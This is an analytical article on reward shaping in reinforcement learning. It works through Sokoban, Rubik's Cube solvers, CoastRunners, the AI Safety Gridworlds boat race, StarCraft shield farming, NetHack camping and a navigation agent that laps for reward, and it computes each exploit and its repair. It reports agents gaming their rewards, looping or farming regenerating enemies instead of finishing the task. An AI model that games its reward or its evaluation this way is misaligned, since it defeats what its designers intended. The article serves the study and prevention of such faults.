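With a penalty of 0.01 per step, looping until time runs out beats solving the level. An agent that first needs ten steps to bring a box to its target still earns 17.8. At 0.1 per step, looping alone no longer beats solving, but the −1 is still necessary because the agent can do both. Each lap still nets 0.4, so the best plan is to loop for as long as time allows and solve the level just before the limit. A designer who checked only whether the agent solved its levels would miss the looping, because the only sign of it would be some very long solutions.

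A penalty of more than a sixth of a point per step would make this lap lose points. But that penalty would have to be large enough for the shortest possible loop in any level, whereas the −1 cancels the gain from a loop of any length.

The 120-step totals are a simplification, because Weber and colleagues let the agent treat the time limit as an interruption. At the cut-off, the agent can add its own estimate of what it would have earned from there on, so it learns roughly as if the level continued for ever. With γ at 0.99, a step penalty of 0.01 and no −1 for pushing a box off a target, endless looping is worth about 15, while solving the level is worth less than 14 even if the agent does it at once. Such an agent would have no reason to finish. Treating the limit as an interruption also has an advantage, because the agent does not keep credit for boxes on targets merely because time ran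 out, which is the problem Grześ found with time limits.

### Is solving always optimal?

Weber and colleagues write that under their scheme "it is always optimal to solve the level" and conclude that the shaping is valid. They give no proof, but the claim is easy to test.

Let the potential Φ be the number of boxes on targets. The +1 and −1 rewards then equal the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with the factor γ left out. Without discounting, the missing factor makes no difference and the claim holds. In a level that starts with no box on a target, an agent that fails can have at most three boxes on targets after 120 steps, so its total is at most 3 − 12 = −9. An agent that succeeds on the last step gets 14 − 12 = 2.

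With discounting, the missing γ gives the agent a small bonus at every step, equal to 1 − γ for each box on a target. At γ = 0.99, this bonus is too small to matter. In the worst case, the agent takes all 120 steps and every box reaches a target on the last step. The 14 points are then discounted to about 4.2, which is still more than the 3 points an agent could get for placing three boxes, however quickly it did so. The step penalties increase the advantage of finishing.

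Bush and colleagues discount more steeply, with γ at 0.97, and charge only 0.01 per step. Three boxes on targets are then worth a bonus of 0.09 per step, nine times the charge. Imagine a level that offers two courses:

- The agent can push three boxes home on steps 5, 10 and 15, in a way that traps the fourth. This is worth 2.30 for the boxes, less 0.33 for walking about for ever, or 1.97.
- It can work more carefully, bring one box home every 20 steps, and solve the level on step 80. This is worth 1.72.

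Here the optimal policy ruins the level. If the careful solution took 60 steps instead of 80, it would be worth 2.87 and would be clearly better than the quick course. The claim therefore fails only for levels that have both a long solution and a quick way to get most of the partial credit. Putting γ back into the formula and setting the potential to zero at the solution fixes the problem, making the quick course worth −0.33 and the careful one 0.60.

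In practice this hardly matters. The best agents of Weber and colleagues needed about 50 steps for a level on average, and Bush and colleagues' agent solved 97.3% of levels that it had not trained on. Still, "always optimal" depends on a discount factor that researchers choose for other reasons, and on a step charge that a later paper cut by a factor of ten. (*Stronger-MAS*, a 2025 system of language-model agents, departs further from the original: its Sokoban reward pays for the share of boxes on targets at every turn, not for the change in it.)

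### Three boxes home and the fourth stuck

Even where solving the level is optimal, an agent may learn to fill three targets and make the fourth impossible to fill. Suppose the shortest route to the third target leads past the fourth box, and the agent pushes that box out of the way, against a wall with no target. Under the original scheme it earns 3 − 12 = −9 for the episode, whereas solving the level in 50 steps would have earned 14 − 5 = 9.

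This is a learning failure, and it could happen because an agent that has never solved a level has never received the reward of 10. It has learned only that putting boxes on targets earns reward, so it gets better at doing that quickly. Placing the boxes in an order that keeps the level solvable often requires a longer walk, and sometimes requires pushing a box off its target to let another one past. Until the agent solves a level that way, these moves seem only to reduce its reward. The scheme also has no penalty for entering a dead end. Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, point out that an agent can still earn reward for pushing a box onto a target after the level has become unsolvable.

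The results of Weber and colleagues fit this diagnosis. They gave several agents the same rewards. A standard network solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion steps of training, and a larger one solved 70%. Their own agent uses a learned model of the game to simulate a few moves before each real one. With five simulated moves it solved 85% of levels, and with 15 it solved more than 90%. They suggest that even short look-ahead lets the agent learn which moves it can't recover from. If reaching dead ends had earned the most reward, a more capable agent should have reached them more often.

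The difference grew with the number of boxes. Weber and colleagues took agents trained on four boxes and tested them on seven, where there are more ways to make a level unsolvable. The agent with look-ahead solved 53% of levels, compared with 23% for the standard network.

A solve rate doesn't show how the failed episodes ended, so a researcher would also have to record how many boxes were on targets at the end of each one and whether the level was still solvable.

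### Search distance as a potential

The number of boxes on targets is a crude measure of progress. It stays the same while the agent walks to a box and pushes it across the room, and it can be three out of four when the puzzle can no longer be solved. Yang and colleagues used a much more exact measure, the number of steps from the agent's current state to the solution, which they computed with A*, a standard search algorithm. They used minus that number as the potential and added the resulting pseudo-reward to the usual Sokoban rewards.

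If d(s) is the distance that A* finds from state s to a solution, the pseudo-reward is d(s) − d(s′), so a step along a shortest solution earns 1 and a step that has to be undone loses 1. Yang and colleagues also leave γ out of the formula, although they train with γ at 0.99. This gives the agent no reason to stall, because the potential, −d(s), is negative.

Dead ends need a separate rule because they have no distance to the solution. When A* finds no solution from the new state, the agent loses d(s) + 1. The pseudo-reward then stays at zero for the rest of the episode.

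Strictly speaking, the shaping theorem does not cover a scheme with this rule, because a true potential gives the same total for every route between the same two states. Here, an agent that ruins the level ten steps from the solution loses 11, and one that ruins it three steps away loses 4, even if both reach the same unsolvable position. The flaw looks harmless, though. Without discounting, an agent that starts at distance D collects D in pseudo-rewards by solving the level and D − 2d − 1 by ruining it at distance d, so ruining it always earns at least 3 less. Giving every dead end the same large negative potential would have satisfied the theorem.

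A* uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which positions to explore first, and it guarantees a shortest solution only if this estimate is never too high. The paper's formula can overestimate the distance because it adds up the distances from every misplaced box to every empty target. With two boxes, each one square from its own target, it also counts each box's distance to the other's target. Some of the "shortest" paths may therefore be too long, but this only makes the guidance a little less accurate.

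Yang and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels with one box, 100 with two and 60 with three, and repeated each experiment five times. On the one-box levels, agents learned in about 60,000 steps without shaping and about four times faster with it. Shaping helped much more on the two- and three-box levels, where agents with it learned to solve the levels within 50,000 steps, while agents without it were still solving only about a fifth of them.

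The levels were easy, with average solutions of 6.5 steps for one box, 12.1 for two and 11.6 for three. The agents were also trained on a fixed set of levels, and Yang and colleagues present the work as a first step towards an agent that can solve new ones.

The main limitation is that A* has to solve a level to calculate the distance to the solution, and it has to do this again for each new state the agent reaches. On hard levels it can't finish in a reasonable time, so the method works best where the designer least needs a learning agent. Yang and colleagues accept this and suggest using the method to quickly train a first agent that can then go on to other levels without the search.

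### Why counting pieces fails on the Rubik's Cube

In Sokoban, the number of boxes on targets is a roughly accurate measure of progress, since many levels can be solved by pushing the boxes onto targets one after another. The equivalent measure for the Rubik's Cube, the number of pieces in place, is badly misleading.

The ordinary 3×3×3 cube has 20 pieces that move, eight corners and twelve edges. It has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, only one of them solved. No state is more than 26 quarter turns from the solution, but *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent that starts from random states and is rewarded only for reaching the solved one might never learn anything. Rewarding the agent for each piece in place seems an obvious remedy.

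*Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (2011) notes that every twist of the cube moves four corners and four edges. One turn before the end of any solution, therefore, exactly eight pieces are out of place and 12 are in place. So if an unsolved cube has more than 12 pieces in place, that number has to fall before the cube can be solved.

Here is an example. Take a solved cube and turn its faces in the order R U′ L′ U R′ U′ L U. The letters stand for clockwise quarter turns of the right, upper and left faces, and a prime mark makes the turn anticlockwise. Three corners have now changed places, and the other 17 pieces are where they belong and the right way round. Undoing the eight turns one by one solves the cube. Along the way, the number of pieces in place goes

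17, 12, 7, 12, 5, 2, 7, 12, 20.

Suppose a designer gives +1 for each piece that moves into place and −1 for each piece that leaves it. This reward is a difference of potentials, so the agent can't profit by turning a face back and forth. But to solve this cube, the agent has to go from 17 pieces in place down to 2, a net loss of 15, before it gains 18 in the last three turns. An agent that learns mainly from the next few rewards will tend to stay at 17. The best policy is unchanged, but the agent may never find it, as with the sliding-puzzle agent that pushes against the wall.

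People who solve the cube are used to moving pieces that are already in place. The usual beginner's method starts with a cross of four edges on the white face. *Bringing Algebraic Hierarchical Decompositions to Concatenative Functional Languages* (2025), which uses the cube as an illustration, explains that later stages move those edges again, but only in sequences that put them back. *ProjectionPathExplorer* (2020), which presents a tool for drawing the paths that different solving methods take, warns that the more pieces are in the right position, the more likely a turn meant to fix something else will disturb them. A count of wrongly coloured squares doesn't indicate how many moves it takes to fix them.

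Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried several measures of this kind on language models in *CubeBench*, without training the models. After each move, the software returned the change in a score, which the model could use or ignore. One score counted correct stickers, another counted complete faces, and a third estimated progress through a common solving method.

GPT-5 solved 75% of the cubes that were one to four moves from the solution when it received them as text with no score. It solved 85% with the count of faces, 65% with the count of stickers and 50% with the estimate of progress. Gao and colleagues think the scores may have conflicted with the model's own search strategy. All three scores helped when GPT-5 had to work from pictures of the cube. With an unfolded picture, for instance, they raised its success rate from 20% to between 45% and 55%. The success rates move in steps of five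 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but a drop from 75% to 50% is harder to dismiss. None of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, solved a cube eight or more moves from the solution, with or without a score.

### Learning the distance instead

A better measure would count the moves left rather than the pieces in place. Before machine learning took over, programs estimated this with large tables. *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* describes a solver with three tables. One gives the number of moves needed to solve the eight corners, and the other two do the same for six edges each. The solver uses the largest of the three numbers as its estimate. It can't add them because one twist may bring pieces from all three groups closer to their solved positions.

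Newer solvers learn the distance to the solution by working from the solved state. McAleer and colleagues' program, DeepCube, scrambles a solved cube with random turns, so some of its training states are only a turn or two from the solution. For each state, it tries all twelve possible quarter turns and trains a neural network to predict the highest total of the next reward and the network's own estimate for the state that follows. The reward is 1 for reaching the solution and −1 for any other move. A state one turn away is therefore worth 1, a state two turns away 0, and a state d turns away 2 − d, so the network learns the distance without any pseudo-reward.

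DeepCube combined this network with a tree search and solved all 640 test cubes, with a median of 30 moves. Its successor, DeepCubeA, learns the distance J directly. As Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, training moves the estimate for each state s towards

J(s) = min (1 + J(s′)),

where the minimum is over the neighbouring states s′, and J is zero at the solution. States one turn away get a distance of 1, which then gives states two turns away a distance of 2, and so on outwards. A version of A* uses these estimates to look for a solution. DeepCubeA solved every test cube, and 60.3% of its solutions were as short as possible.

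On a shortest solution, the true distance to the solved state falls by one with every turn, while the number of pieces in place rises and falls. DeepCube's solutions show how much temporary disorder good play involves. The 14 three-turn patterns it used most often all had the form "make a turn, make another, undo the first". McAleer and colleagues explain that this form lets a solver move particular pieces without disturbing others.

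The estimates don't have to be perfect, because the search makes up for many of their errors. Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, train a network to predict how many random turns produced a given state. This is a rough guide to the distance, since some of the turns may have cancelled out. Their program then explores many lines at once and keeps the most promising states after each turn. When it kept about 260,000 states, 75.4% of its solutions were optimal. Keeping about 17 million with the same type of network raised this to 97.3%, and taking the best answer from 26 networks raised it to 98.4%. The approach also solved the 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) reports a network that relies less on search. It solved every 2×2×2 test case by taking the network's top-ranked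 move at each turn, while Chervov and colleagues' method found no solutions with such a narrow search.

Agostinelli and colleagues also applied DeepCubeA to Sokoban, where it solved all 1,000 test levels. They trained it on states made by starting from solved levels and pulling the boxes away, which guarantees that each training state has a solution.

All of these solvers keep knowledge about how to reach the goal out of the reward, as Sutton and Barto advise. But the designer needs a simulator that can work backwards from the solution, and the solver usually has to search during play.

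Lin and Liang (2024) wanted to avoid both in *Solving Rubik's Cube Without Tricky Sampling*, but their method reintroduces the pseudo-reward. Their network is trained on random turns from scrambled cubes to estimate the number of turns between any two states. After each turn, the agent's reward is the negative base-1.2 logarithm of the estimated distance to the solution, with a fixed reward of 100 for solving the cube. The reward is −12.6 at an estimated distance of 10, −3.8 at a distance of 2, and 0 at a distance of 1.

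This rewards the agent for being near the solution rather than for getting nearer, so it is not potential-based. The agent gains nothing by stalling as long as the estimates stay at 1 or above, but an estimate of 0.5 for an unsolved state would turn the penalty into a reward of 3.8 per visit. The agent rarely, if ever, got stuck this way in Lin and Liang's tests, where it solved more than 99.4% of 50,000 scrambled 2×2×2 cubes without any search. They have not extended the method to the 3×3×3 cube, which they expect to require a much larger network.

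### Leaving the choice to the user

PUZZLES, the benchmark from Estermann and colleagues, leaves it to users to define rewards for partial progress. After each move, the software provides a copy of the puzzle's complete internal state. Users can write a wrapper, a short piece of code that reads this state and changes the reward before the agent receives it. Estermann and colleagues suggest a penalty for breaking a rule of the puzzle, or a reward for getting part of the final solution right.

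Whether that second suggestion is good depends on the puzzle. In a Sudoku with only one solution, the agent never has to erase a correct digit, so the number of correct digits reliably measures progress, as long as the wrapper takes back the reward when the agent erases one. Fifteen, the sliding puzzle in the same collection, is more like the Rubik's Cube because the agent often has to move tiles that are already in place. Users therefore have to check whether the reward suits each puzzle, since code that works for Sudoku could be misleading in Fifteen.

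The software can end an episode when the agent has returned to exactly the same state too often. Estermann and colleagues introduced this option to avoid wasting training time, but it also partly protects against reward cycles. In a test with DreamerV3 and a limit of 100,000 steps, ending episodes after more than ten visits to a state raised the share of solved puzzles from about 25% to 32%. With a limit of 10,000 steps, it made no real difference. If a user accidentally writes a reward cycle into a wrapper, the same setting would limit the agent to about ten passes through the cycle. But if each pass earns 1 and the solution earns 10, the agent can still double its reward by looping before it solves the puzzle.

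Estermann and colleagues also tested *action masking*, which helps the agent without changing the reward. It removes moves that would have no effect, such as pushing the cursor against the edge of the board, so agents waste less time and come across the solution more often. An agent with masking learned to solve Pegs, which none of the algorithms solved without it.

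## Boat race, NetHack, StarCraft and robot navigation: rewards that can be collected again

Without the −1 for pushing a box off its target, a Sokoban agent can earn the same reward repeatedly by pushing a box off and back on. In many games, the agent doesn't have to undo its own work, because targets reappear after the player hits them, damaged enemies recover, and new monsters replace dead ones. An agent rewarded for hitting targets or fighting enemies may earn more reward by staying near them than by playing on.

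### A boat race that the agent never finished

Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play for this score. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would reflect a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

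OpenAI adds that a boat cannot score as much by completing the course in the normal way. The targets had therefore made circling the optimal behavior, and more training would not have sent the boat to the finish. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as shaping rewards, although the game's makers, not the researchers, added them for players who already knew they were supposed to win the race.

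A reward of one point per target may or may not get a boat to follow a course, depending on where the targets are and how soon they reappear. Suppose the course has 60 targets and takes two minutes. If the boat can circle a lagoon with three targets in five seconds, it can earn 72 points in two minutes, more than it would by following the course. If the three targets were further apart and a lap took ten seconds, circling would earn only 36. The same would be true if a lap still took five seconds but the targets took ten seconds to reappear.

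Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had lacked a lagoon.

OpenAI suggested several remedies, including having the agent imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish, and asking people to rate its attempts. A very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. OpenAI also suggested inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that the agent could carry over the wrong lesson, such as that driving off the road hardly matters. A simpler fix, for anyone able to change the game, would be to remove each target permanently once the boat hits it, which would limit the lagoon's value to three points.

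### A copy with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the boat race to a ring of eight squares, where every second square has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent earns 3 when it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 at every step. An episode lasts 100 steps.

A full lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. The agent can also step on and off one arrow square repeatedly, alternately earning 2 and losing 1. An agent that races properly receives the same sequence of rewards, because it too enters an arrow square on every second step. Both behaviors earn 50 in an episode, and their returns are equal under any discount factor.

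A graph of the agent's rewards would therefore look the same whether it was racing or not. To tell the two apart, Leike and colleagues gave the environment a second score, the performance function, which measures the boat's clockwise travel minus its anticlockwise travel. Over 100 steps, racing scores 12.5 laps and stepping back and forth scores about zero. The agent does not receive this score, so it cannot learn to exploit it.

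The researchers trained two standard deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, with 20 runs per agent, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to earn a high reward but scored badly on performance. The researchers write that the agents "dither" instead of completing the race.

Racing earned just as much reward, so the reward alone does not explain why the agents dithered. They probably did so because dithering is easier to find. It requires the right move on only two squares, while racing requires the right move on all eight. An agent that has found the shorter pattern cannot earn more by looking further.

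Leike and colleagues judge an agent by a score it has never seen, which some readers may think unfair. They reply that designers of real systems often leave out part of what they want, and that the test is meant to show what happens when they do. They also note that a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it. The method requires someone to write a separate performance function for each environment, and passing the tests does not prove that there are no faults.

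Leike and colleagues correctly trace the loophole to the fact that the reward is not potential-based, but a purely potential-based reward would not work here either. Each lap returns the boat to its starting square, so without discounting, rewards derived from a potential that depends only on the square add up to zero over the lap. The task is to keep circling the track, so the designer has to reward that directly.

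The designer can subtract 3 when the boat leaves an arrow square backwards. Stepping on and off then loses 2 each time, and a proper lap still earns 4. A designer could easily penalise *entering* an arrow square against the arrow instead, since that seems the natural counterpart of the reward. That penalty would never apply to a boat moving back and forth, which backs off the arrow square onto a plain one and then re-enters in the permitted direction.

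### Enemies that recover

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side has its own agent, and the agents have to work together to defeat units controlled by the game. The agents share one reward, which by default they earn for damaging enemies, killing them and winning the battle.

Some of the enemies belong to a race called the Protoss, whose units have shields that absorb damage and slowly recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents had the chance to kill a Protoss enemy, they held back, let its shield recover and shot the shield down again.

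The software scales the rewards so that a team should earn 20 at most. Suppose there are five enemies, each with 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and the bonuses for killing them and winning add 250 points. The total is 1,000, so each point of damage earns 0.02, and removing one enemy's shield earns 1. Removing the same enemy's shield twenty more times earns as much as winning the battle outright, and the team may still be able to win afterwards.

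The default reward adds to this incentive. According to *UneVEn* (2020), it is based on the absolute value of the change in the enemies' health and shields. The team can therefore earn reward when an enemy's shield grows back as well as when the team shoots it off.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the exploit developing during training. Its algorithm, MA-Trace, mastered all but one of the benchmark's 14 battles. In the other, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which are stronger in close combat. After a little training, the agents won almost every time. Then their average return rose quickly, while their win rate fell and became unstable. The agents had already learned to win, then switched to behavior that earned more reward, which is good evidence that the reward was at fault. They could in principle have kept the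 enemies alive for a while and then killed them, but a longer fight probably gave them more chances to lose units or run out of time.

A researcher could have caught this by checking the returns, without watching any battles. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight copy of the benchmark, notes that returns in the original can exceed the supposed maximum of 20 because health and shields regenerate. A team with a return above 20 must have been rewarded more than once for removing the same health or shield points. A return below 20 doesn't rule this out, because a team could exploit one enemy's shield and then lose the battle.

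Dharna and colleagues write that a patch later closed the exploit. A designer has several ways to do this:

- Keep the sign of the change, so that the team loses as much when a shield grows back as it earned by removing it.
- Reward only kills, since dead enemies do not recover. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) includes a reward of this type in its tests on SMAX, a similar set of battles. It splits a fixed bonus equally among the enemies, and the team earns one share for each kill.
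- Reward only the result. The benchmark has an option that gives +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

MA-Trace's developers considered rewarding only the result prohibitively hard to learn from in most of the battles. It also didn't rule out unintended strategies, although it looks like the safest choice. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without shaping, in which the rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the software let them control their units. StarCraft's own computer player then took over, and it was fairly good at winning. The benchmark's designers changed what happened at the boundary so that the computer player no longer took over.

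### Monsters that keep coming

NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, has a similar problem without any recovery. To win, a player must reach the bottom of a dungeon, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. Winning, called Ascension, is so rare that an agent could not learn from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

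According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition learned to "camp" on early levels, killing monsters there instead of descending. The deeper levels are more dangerous, and an agent that dies earns nothing more.

Dharna and colleagues blame the score, which they call an imperfect substitute for progress towards Ascension. The score clearly failed to lead the agents to Ascension, but this doesn't show that camping was the best way to score. An agent good enough to survive the whole dungeon might have scored more by going down, in which case camping was a learning failure. The evidence against the reward itself is much stronger in the CoastRunners and Zealot cases.

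The camping agent also differs from the StarCraft team in never earning reward from the same monster twice. Each dead monster stays dead, and another arrives. Checking for moves that restore an earlier position would therefore not reveal the problem, and rewarding each monster only once would not fix it. The designer would need to limit the total reward or measure progress differently.

Depth is one candidate for the potential. The agent would gain reward for each level it went down and lose the same amount for each level it went up, so it could not profit by using the same stairs repeatedly. But after taking the amulet, the agent has to climb back up, and it would lose reward for every level of the return. The potential would have to rise with depth before the agent has the amulet and with height afterwards, so the designer would need to know more about how to win than using the score requires.

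### A robot that turned round for reward

The clearest account of a repeatable reward and how it was fixed comes from simulated robot navigation. In image-goal navigation, the agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to find the place where a given photograph was taken. It sees through its own camera and can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop, which ends the episode.

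A common pseudo-reward for such tasks is the reduction in distance to the goal at each step. In *Zero Experience Required*, Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022) thought this was not enough when the goal was given as a photograph. If the photograph showed an oven, the agent could stop nearby, facing a book on the counter, and still receive the full reward. To encourage the agent to connect the photograph with what it saw, they also rewarded it for turning towards the photographed view once it was close.

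Let d be the distance to the goal in metres, and let α be the angle, in radians, between the agent's view and the view in the photograph. The reward at step t is

r = (d before − d after) + [d after ≤ 1] × (α before − α after) − 0.01.

The square bracket equals 1 if the agent is within a metre of the goal and 0 otherwise, so turning affects the reward only inside that radius. The last term penalizes each step. If the agent stops inside the radius, it earns another 5, and if it is also within 25 degrees of the right view, it earns 5 more.

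In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained a stronger agent with this reward, and it learned never to stop. It walked into the radius, turned to face the right way, walked out, turned back and started again.

In one such lap, the photograph was taken facing north, and the agent starts 1.1 metres north of the goal, facing south. It steps forward to 0.85 metres from the goal, which is inside the radius, but it is still facing away from the photographed view. Six turns of 30 degrees then bring it to face north, and each earns a reward of π/6, or about 0.52. It steps forward out of the radius, and six more turns return it to its starting position and direction. Those last six turns undo its progress in turning north, but because it makes them outside the radius, the only penalty is the usual one for each step.

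| Part of the lap | Steps | Distance term | Angle term, original | Angle term, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in, facing south | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn to face north | 6 | 0 | +3.14 | +3.14 |
| Step out, facing north | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −3.14 |
| Turn to face south | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total before step charges | 14 | 0 | +3.14 | 0 |

The penalties for the 14 steps total 0.14, so each lap earns 3.00 under the original reward. Yadav and colleagues allow up to 1,000 steps per episode, enough for 71 laps and a total reward of about 213. An agent that stops the first time it faces north earns about 13.3.

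Discounting reduces the advantage of lapping over stopping but doesn't eliminate it. If γ is 0.99, lapping forever is worth about 22 and stopping at the first opportunity is worth about 12.5. The agent faces the same choice on every lap, so unless it keeps track of the time limit, it never has a reason to stop, and every episode ends in failure.

Inside the radius, the original reward did penalize turning away from the right view, by exactly the amount the agent gained by turning towards it. The loophole exists only because this penalty does not apply outside the radius.

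### Closing the loop

Yadav and colleagues replaced the software's angle α with α̂, which equals α inside the radius and is always π outside it, as if the agent were facing the wrong way. The angle term becomes α̂ before − α̂ after, and it now applies everywhere.

When the agent in the example steps out of the radius facing north, α̂ jumps from 0 to π and the agent loses 3.14, which is everything it had earned by turning. It now loses 0.14 over the whole lap. An agent that first enters the radius already facing the right way still gets the full 3.14 as soon as it enters.

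The new term is a difference of potentials, with −α̂ as the potential. It omits the discount factor, but this is harmless here for the same reason as in the Sokoban reward based on search distance.

The effect depended on how capable the agent was. Yadav and colleagues report the success rate and SPL, an efficiency measure that gives less credit for a success if the agent took a long route. With a fairly small image-processing network, the correction barely changed the success rate, from 60.6% to 59.9%, but raised SPL from 27.9% to 33.5%. With a larger network pretrained on 1.45 million images, success rose from 76.5% to 82.0% and SPL from 44.1% to 58.7%.

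These figures probably understate the damage, because the researchers tested each agent every 25 million steps and reported results from the version with the highest success rate. The larger agent trained for 500 million steps and began to exploit the original reward after about 300 million. Its training reward then rose sharply while its success rate and SPL fell steeply, so the final version was much worse than the one reported.

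Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the fault because it appears only in large enough experiments. Al-Halah and colleagues had reported good results with the same reward, but their agent may never have become skilled enough to find the loop. If so, a successful training run is weak evidence that a reward is safe for a more skilled agent.

*Think before Go* (2026) still builds on the original reward, but observes that it leaves the agent prone to short-range oscillation and backtracking. It therefore adds two penalties, one for every metre walked and one for returning to places the agent has just left. Together they raised SPL from 66.2% to 71.2% and success from 93.4% to 94.0%. Either penalty alone improved SPL but lowered the success rate by nearly two points.

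It is hard to say whether these penalties would stop the lap. The agent walks half a metre per lap, so if the software also counted two returns, the penalties would need a weight of at least 1.2 to cancel the 3.00 it earns. The experiments don't settle the question either, because the navigation agent trained for only 20 million steps, while Yadav and colleagues' agent found the loop after 300 million.

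### What each repair costs

Giving each reward only once requires a record of what the agent has already been rewarded for. In CoastRunners, the targets missing from the screen would be that record. For StarCraft, the software could store the lowest level each enemy's health and shield had reached, and reward only damage that went below it.

The agent also needs access to the record. Otherwise two situations that look identical to it can bring different rewards, and it may keep returning to a place where there is nothing left to collect. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) addresses this in a navigation task whose reward depends on the closest the agent has yet come to its goal. It adds that closest distance to the state, which also allows the shaping theorem to apply. Adding a record makes the learning problem larger. In the 3×3 sliding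 puzzle, a one-time reward for each of the eight tiles would require tracking which rewards had been given, which could multiply the 181,440 states by as much as 256.

If each reward can be collected only once, a boat could still go out of its way for the three targets in the lagoon. But the most it can gain from them is fixed, so the designer can compare that amount with the reward for finishing.

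*Penalizing the reverse move* needs no record of which rewards the agent has already collected, and for a simple puzzle it may take one extra line of code, like the −1 in Sokoban. But it is hard to find every way the agent can lose progress. The boat backs off the arrow square instead of entering it the wrong way, and the robot turns round where it can do so without a penalty. In StarCraft, the shields grow back without any move by the agents. The designer also has to get the size of the penalty right, as with the bicycle.

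Using a difference of potentials sets all of these penalties automatically, even for loops nobody thought of. But the designer has to choose a sensible value everywhere, including where the measure was previously undefined, as Yadav and colleagues did when they set the angle to π outside the radius. The software also has to compute the potential at every step, which is easy in a simulator where the agent's position is available but much harder for a robot with only a camera. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tries to relieve the designer of this work by using a model that processes images and text to help construct the potential.

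A correct potential can still hinder training. The Stalkers' best tactic is to shoot while the Zealots are far away and run when they come close. With signed rewards, the team loses a little reward whenever it runs, because the Zealots' shields regenerate. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but an agent that has not yet learned to win may learn to avoid running.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) points out that distance to the goal is the most natural potential in navigation, but that how the designer calculates it can greatly affect the results. Straight-line distance may lead the agent to a wall with the goal on the other side. Yadav and colleagues use the length of the shortest walkable path, which avoids this problem but requires a map of every building used for training.

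## Keys and doors: milestone rewards written by language models

A door that an agent has unlocked normally stays unlocked, whereas shields grow back and targets reappear. Rewards for lasting milestones like unlocking a door should therefore be harder to exploit. Researchers often test them in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles in which an agent can turn, step forward, pick things up and open doors.

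In the puzzle on the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. Solving it earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and failing earns nothing. The boards range from 5×5 to 16×16. In the harder KeyCorridor puzzle, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door. The key is in another room, and the instructions don't give the key's location.

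The usual remedy is a small reward for each stage, such as 0.2 for picking up the key and a similar amount for opening the door.

### Paid once or paid at every step

A designer can reward the agent when it picks up the key or for as long as it holds the key. The two versions may differ by only a line of code but have very different effects.

A one-time reward of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the episode's total, whatever the agent does next. If the agent instead earns 0.01 for every step on which it holds the key, the total depends on how long it holds the key. MiniGrid's usual limit on the 8×8 board is 640 steps, so an agent that picks up the key on step 40 and then does nothing useful can collect 6 points. Solving the puzzle earns less than 1 and ends the episode, so the agent collects no more bonuses.

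Discounting limits the total reward for holding the key. With γ at 0.99, holding it forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, about as much as solving the puzzle. In general, a reward given at every step can be worth up to 1/(1 − γ) times its per-step value, or 100 times here. A designer who compares 0.01 with the task reward of 1 will badly underestimate the incentive to keep holding the key.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of reward in a small Pacman game. The agent earned 10 points for eating all the food and lost 10 if the ghost caught it. With no other reward, it won 0.1% of games after 500 training episodes and 96.0% after 2,500. With an extra point for each food pellet, it won 33.0% after 500 episodes and 98.4% after 2,500.

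The agent also received a point for every move it survived. After 2,500 episodes it won only 12.9% of games. It concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating pellets, and the ghost eventually caught it. Each pellet disappears when the agent eats it, but the agent can earn the survival reward on every move.

Zhai and colleagues advise keeping repeatable rewards small relative to the reward for reaching the goal. They cite OpenAI's agents for the battle game Dota 2, which earned 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, but only 0.006 for gaining gold. The advice is sensible, but the designer still has to multiply each small reward by the number of times the agent can collect it.

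### What one-time milestones save

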